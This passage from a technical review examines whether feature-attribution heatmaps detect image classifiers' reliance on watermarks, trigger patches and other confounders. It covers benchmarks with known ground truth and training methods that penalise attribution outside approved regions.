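The trigger-patch experiments in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* allow a comparison of both kinds of method on the same networks. The researchers pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the networks could not simply learn to detect sharp edges. After training, a smiley-face patch caused validation images to be classified as "bullfrog", its assigned label, 95.8% of the time. The other three patches produced their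 assigned labels on 92% to 98% of images.

Five of the six perturbation methods beat the edge filter on average: occlusion, LIME, Shapley value sampling, and two simple methods that replace or shuffle features. The input gradient was the only one of the ten gradient-based methods to do so. GradientSHAP did not, though both it and Shapley value sampling are meant to estimate Shapley values.

The benchmark did not measure false alarms, but two of its patches would make this easy. One was a green star. The researchers added it to training images of wallets and labeled them as orangutans. For each of these images, they also added the star to an image of something else and kept the correct label. Training therefore encouraged the network to respond to the star on wallets and ignore it elsewhere. Comparing maps of starred wallets with maps of other starred objects would test for false alarms within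 a single network, using the same patch, which the network had seen equally often in both settings.

Perturbation methods can still raise false alarms, such as when an unfamiliar watermark disturbs a clean network. They also do not all work equally well, since LIME performed worse than SHAP on the X-rays.

### Models that have to use a chosen feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made it possible to know whether a model relies on an artifact. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned each photograph a label at random, and added an artifact to all the photographs with one of the labels. Because the labels are random, the bird no longer predicts the label. A model that ignores the artifact can only guess, so one with 95% accuracy must be using it.

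This improves on the 2020 experiment with dogs in bamboo forests and birds in the sky, in which the background counted as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset and found that it could classify accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so an attribution map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

They trained 100 networks, each with one of five artifacts (a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue), and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. The score was the share of absolute attribution inside the region $F$ that the artifact could alter:

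$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The correct answer is close to 1 whatever the size of the region, while a random map scores the region's share of the image.

None of the five methods (the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image. By my calculation, a pixel inside the region received on average about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, although the pixels outside had no bearing on the label.

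The methods usually detected a watermark better when it was present than when the model relied on its absence. In the second case, the correct map highlights the empty place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues point out that a method like LIME can hide a watermark but cannot add a missing one. An auditor who looks only at images without the watermark is therefore likely to get a misleading explanation of the model's answers.

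They also followed the networks through training, as accuracy rose and the networks came to depend more on the artifact. Only SHAP's attribution to the watermark rose consistently with accuracy. For the other combinations of method and artifact, the trend was weak or noisy, so the maps hardly reflected the networks' growing reliance on the artifact.

Visibility affected even the most successful combination. When Zhou and colleagues varied the watermark's font size within a fixed region, SHAP gave the region more attribution for larger text. The correct attribution was the same at every size because the networks had no other useful information. SHAP is thus weakest on the least visible marks, which people are also most likely to overlook.

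In a last experiment, they made the birds partly informative again by keeping the original label with probability $r$. If a model has perfect accuracy with the artifact and at most $r$ without it, the artifact's share of the Shapley value for accuracy is

$$\frac{v(\text{artifact})}{v(\text{artifact})+v(\text{bird})}\ge 1.5-r$$

The artifact should receive all of the attribution at $r=0.5$ and at least 70% at $r=0.8$. SHAP's attribution to the watermark clearly fell as $r$ rose, as it should. Its attribution to the other artifacts showed no such trend, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

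Zhou and colleagues analysed only networks that had learned to use an artifact, so their experiments tested whether attributions miss an artifact the network uses, but not whether they highlight one it ignores. The researchers argue that a method should ignore an uninformative decoy, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, but their main image experiments did not include one.

### Simulated rules with decoys

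*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) did include decoys. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images containing up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The label follows a known rule. In a simple case, it is 1 if the large box is present, whatever else is in the image. In a more complex case, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

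Kim and colleagues trained a network on each of seven rules and checked its predictions on every combination of objects to confirm that it had learned the intended rule. They then measured the share of attribution that fell on the objects that mattered for a given image, and the share that fell on the objects that did not, which were just as white and sharp-edged. The second share measures false alarms within a map.

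With the two simple rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and several other methods put more than half of their attribution on the relevant object on average, while the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did not. For every method, adding an irrelevant object shifted attribution away from the relevant one, even though the network's rule had not changed.

The five complex rules were harder. The best methods barely reached half on average, and some put almost as much attribution on the wrong objects as on the right ones. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for networks whose rule did not use it there. Someone who saw only these maps could not have told the networks apart. Larger standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, gave similar results.

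The black background probably makes some of the methods look better than they are. In an image with a single object, a method that always assigns zero to black pixels puts all its attribution on that object, even if the network has random weights. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst results of every method, including the simple rules, fell far below one half.

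### Brain scans

Results from photographs and black squares may not carry over to medical images, in which the relevant structures are often faint and have no sharp outline. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested attribution on about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They left the scans unaltered and changed what the networks had to predict, so that the answer depended on a known part of the brain.

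The volume of one structure, such as the hippocampus, is not suitable as it stands, because it goes along with head size, age and the volume of everything else. A network could estimate it without looking at the hippocampus. Siegel and colleagues therefore subtracted the part that they could predict from other brain measurements:

$$t=v-\sum_k b_k g_k$$

where $v$ is the raw measurement, the $g_k$ are patterns shared across the brain, and the $b_k$ are regression weights. When they removed the target region from the scans, a network could no longer predict $t$ at all.

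A hit meant that the target was among the three most highlighted brain regions, and a false positive meant that strong attribution appeared more than 2 centimetres away from it. Grad-CAM often missed the target. LRP, with the composite rules that its users usually recommend for photographs, often highlighted distant regions. SmoothGrad had many hits and few false positives. On ordinary photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse, so a method's performance on photographs is a poor guide to its performance on scans.

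Contrast seems to be part of the reason. LRP did much better on the ventricles, which are large and stand out, than on fainter structures deep in the brain. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the rules favouring positive contributions, including the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$, draw relevance towards high-contrast boundaries. Gradient-times-input, the most basic form of LRP, performed well on the same networks.

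The choice of attribution method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues applied LRP and SmoothGrad to a network that estimates age from brain scans, and compared patients with multiple sclerosis to similar healthy people. LRP assigned the ventricles more importance in the patients than in the healthy people, but SmoothGrad assigned them less.

The false positives here are misplaced attributions from networks that rely on the target region, so their rate does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a sound model. Siegel and colleagues also deliberately removed confounding, and they did not test occlusion or region-based SHAP.

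They argue that any attribution far from the target must be an error of the method, but the way they constructed $t$ makes this uncertain. It is a raw measurement minus a brain-wide component, so a network might predict it best by combining the signal from the hippocampus with an estimate of that component from the rest of the brain. The rest of the brain would then be a suppressor, and removing the hippocampus would still make the predictions no better than guessing. SmoothGrad's tidy maps suggest that the networks did little of this, since gradients normally do highlight suppressors. A more direct check would be to hide everything except the target region and measure how much accuracy remains.

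## Whether removing attribution from a confounder removes reliance on it

If heatmaps track reliance, then training a model to keep its heatmap off the watermark should also make its predictions independent of the watermark. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a training method on this inference. Someone first marks an approved region in the training images, such as the animal. The model then minimises its usual classification loss plus a penalty on attribution anywhere else:

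$$L=\sum_n\left[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_{ni}\,a_{ni}^2\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $a_{ni}$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in image $n$, $m_{ni}$ is 0 inside the approved region and 1 outside it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues used a form of the input gradient as the attribution and added a small penalty on large weights.

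Decoy MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient on the squares raised accuracy to that level, so in this case removing attribution from the confounder also removed the network's reliance on it.

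### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

A gradient describes small changes, but a watermark is usually either there or not. Let $w$ be the strength of a watermark, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose the model's output depends on nothing else:

$$f(w)=3w^2-2w^3,\qquad f'(w)=6w(1-w)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 when the watermark appears, but the gradient is zero at both $w=0$ and $w=1$. If every training image has one of these two values, the penalty is zero even though the model relies completely on the watermark. Integrated Gradients with an unmarked baseline would still give a full watermark a score of 1, so this loophole depends on the attribution method.

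Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same problem in a small network trained on two-dimensional data. The network ignored the forbidden feature near every training point, but its decision boundary curved between those points. Heavily smoothing the whole model fixed this but risked suppressing useful features too. They got better results by combining the penalty with training on images with altered confounder pixels. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the gradient over a whole neighbourhood of altered confounders. In the example above, the gradient reaches 1.5 at $w=0.5$, so a wide enough neighbourhood would reveal the model's reliance on the watermark.

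The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. The last column shows the best result from any method that also used altered confounders.

| Images | Study | No penalty | Gradient penalty | With altered confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a decoy filling half the image | Heo and colleagues | 10.5% | 46.2% | 95.8% |
| Digits with a small grey square | Ghitu and colleagues | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
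| Skin lesions, some with a coloured patch | Heo and colleagues | 55.9% | 60.2% | 67.5% |
| Skin lesions, some with a coloured patch | Ghitu and colleagues | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Plant leaves on a laboratory background | Heo and colleagues | 54.8% | 68.2% | 80.1% |
| Plant leaves on a laboratory background | Ghitu and colleagues | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

The plain gradient penalty helped every time, so gradients carry some information about reliance. The gap between its results and those in the last column suggests that much of the reliance can remain under the penalty, although some of the gap may reflect damage to the useful features. In Ghitu and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, for example, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 82% to 73%.

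### Crosses and chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better maps and better generalisation go together. They compared an ordinary network with five alternatives:

- Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask both penalise gradients outside the approved mask.
- ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference between the network's internal representations of the shuffled and original images.
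- The adversarial method does something similar, using a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart.
- The masked-image method simply trains on the shuffled images.

In the synthetic task, the networks were trained to classify images by whether they contained one cross or two. A box in one of the lower corners indicated the correct class in training but the wrong class in every test image. The ordinary network relied on the box and had an area under the ROC curve of 0, meaning it ranked the test images in exactly the wrong order. The alternatives all avoided the shortcut, though the two gradient penalties made training unstable. Across all the networks, those whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better on the test.

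The masked-image network was an exception. It generalised, but its average Integrated Gradients map still highlighted the box. Its training images contained no intact box, so it resembles the clean networks in the watermark study, whose maps also highlighted an artifact they could not have learned about. The network may still have responded to the box. Every test image had one, so if a box shifts the output by the same amount in either corner, it doesn't change the ranking of the images. The map could then be accurate without indicating a shortcut.

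Averaging probably made the box more prominent, because it stays in place while the crosses move. But the maps of the other alternatives were averaged the same way and did not highlight the box.

For the first medical task, Viviano and colleagues combined X-rays from two hospital collections and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. Of the patients with the condition, 90% came from one collection in the training set and 90% from the other in the test set. The second task was to recognise pneumonia. The confounder was the direction of the X-ray, and its correlation with the disease was likewise reversed in the test set. A network that used only the collection or the direction would have an area under the curve of about 0.1 on the test images.

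The table shows the overlap between the approved mask and an equal number of the most highlighted pixels on the input-gradient map. Overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: area under the curve | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: area under the curve | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
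| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff generalised best, although its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, the masked-image networks had the highest average performance, again without better maps. Viviano and colleagues conclude that they now doubt heatmaps are useful for diagnosing this kind of overfitting.

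A network can, however, rely less on a confounder and still generalise poorly. GradMask raised the area under the curve for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.49. A network that stopped using the direction of the X-ray but learned little about pneumonia would score about 0.5, so the better attribution map may well have come with less reliance on the confounder.

The row for Right for the Right Reasons provides little evidence about attribution penalties, because the hyperparameter search selected $\lambda=0.0001$ for both tasks, the lowest value in its range. The penalty was probably too weak to matter.

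The masks are a more basic problem because they may not exclude the whole confounder. In the synthetic task, the approved region contained the crosses, and the confounder lay outside it. In the X-ray tasks, the approved region was either a circle that left out the edges of the image or boxes drawn around signs of pneumonia. Janizek and colleagues' maps suggested that the direction of an X-ray is visible even in the lungs, so a pneumonia network could have all its attribution inside the boxes and still rely on the direction. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a confounder from inside the mask. This could explain why the maps and the networks' accuracy were related for the crosses but not for the X-rays, even if the maps were accurate.

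Choosing $\lambda$ also required validation images in which the association between the confounder and the label was reversed. When Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the same bias as the training set and fixed $\lambda$ at 1, ActDiff scored 0.33 on pneumonia, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.37. Anyone who has images with the reversed association can measure a model's reliance on the confounder directly, without a heatmap.

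### Better maps with little change in behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, avoided some of these problems by building images in which they controlled both the object and the shortcut. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, two standard small-image datasets, and trained networks to name the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images, compared with 10% by chance. The networks were a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

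Two of their methods penalised the input-gradient map, either for attribution outside the object or for differing from the object's outline. Two others used the outline to alter the training images. One, Sufficiency, also trained the network on copies that showed only the object, and the other trained it to be uncertain when the object was missing.

The attribution penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy on test images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average, compared with up to 4.8 points for altering the training images. These accuracy figures may be too high, because the main analysis chose each method's strength by its accuracy on those same test images.

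Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance directly. They showed each network the object alone on a plain background, then the shortcut alone, and took the difference in accuracy:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A negative value means the network does better with the shortcut than with the clothing. With the ordinary ResNet18, the value was negative for the coloured square at all three strengths, but for backgrounds and tints only when they matched the class more often. Sufficiency shifted the networks towards the object most reliably, especially for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. The attribution penalties sometimes did too, but less consistently and by smaller amounts.

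The tint is a poor test of whether removing attribution removes reliance, because it also colours the object. A model could rely entirely on the clothing's colour even if its attribution map were confined to the clothing. The square is a better test because it sits in the corner, apart from the object, so the gap between the map and the model's behaviour is harder to explain by the mask.

One possible reason for the gap is that the penalties depended only on how attribution was distributed across the image. Suppose the gradients on the object and on the square each add up to 1. If training raises the object's total to 9, the square's share falls from 50% to 10%, although the output is as sensitive to the square as before. The study does not show whether this happened in the networks.

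The maps improved most for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For the same networks, occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. These three methods measure changes in the output, so their smaller improvement fits the small change in the networks' behaviour. This suggests that penalising one kind of map may leave another kind informative.

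### Maps that training has altered

Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Heatmaps might distinguish most ordinary confounded models from balanced ones, but training a model to remove attribution from the confounder could still produce an unusual model that uses the shortcut without the heatmap showing it.

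*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "spurious mapping" for cases where a network satisfies a training loss based on Grad-CAM while its decisions still depend on the background. This happened on some tasks, such as COVID-19 detection, but not on others, such as recognising dog breeds. Penalising LRP maps worked better. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* reports that, in three experiments with artificial background cues, the cues no longer influenced the decisions of networks trained this way. With a similar penalty, Attri-Net's maps no longer highlighted text added to the images, but Attri-Net, unlike ordinary classifiers, computes its predictions from its maps.

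A failed penalty is therefore weak evidence against the heatmaps of ordinary models. Dembinsky and colleagues note that an ordinary network's map can be highly faithful because it highlights the square the network relies on. The masked-image network is more relevant to an auditor because nobody had optimised its map, so Goodhart's law cannot explain why the map highlighted the box.

Some evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from twenty networks that Viviano and colleagues trained without any penalty on the maps. They trained ten on X-rays with the confounder and ten on X-rays where it was unrelated to the disease.

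| Attribution method | Enlarged heart: confounded | Enlarged heart: balanced | Pneumonia: confounded | Pneumonia: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The confounded networks' maps overlapped less with the approved region than the balanced networks' maps did in all six comparisons. The differences are roughly two to three and a half times the standard deviation between networks with the same training, which would be enough to separate most confounded networks from balanced ones. But the two groups were tested on different X-rays. Most of the ill patients in the confounded networks' test set came from one collection or had X-rays taken in one direction, while the balanced networks' test set was evenly mixed. Some of the difference in overlap may therefore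 come from the images, and testing both groups on the same X-rays would show how much.
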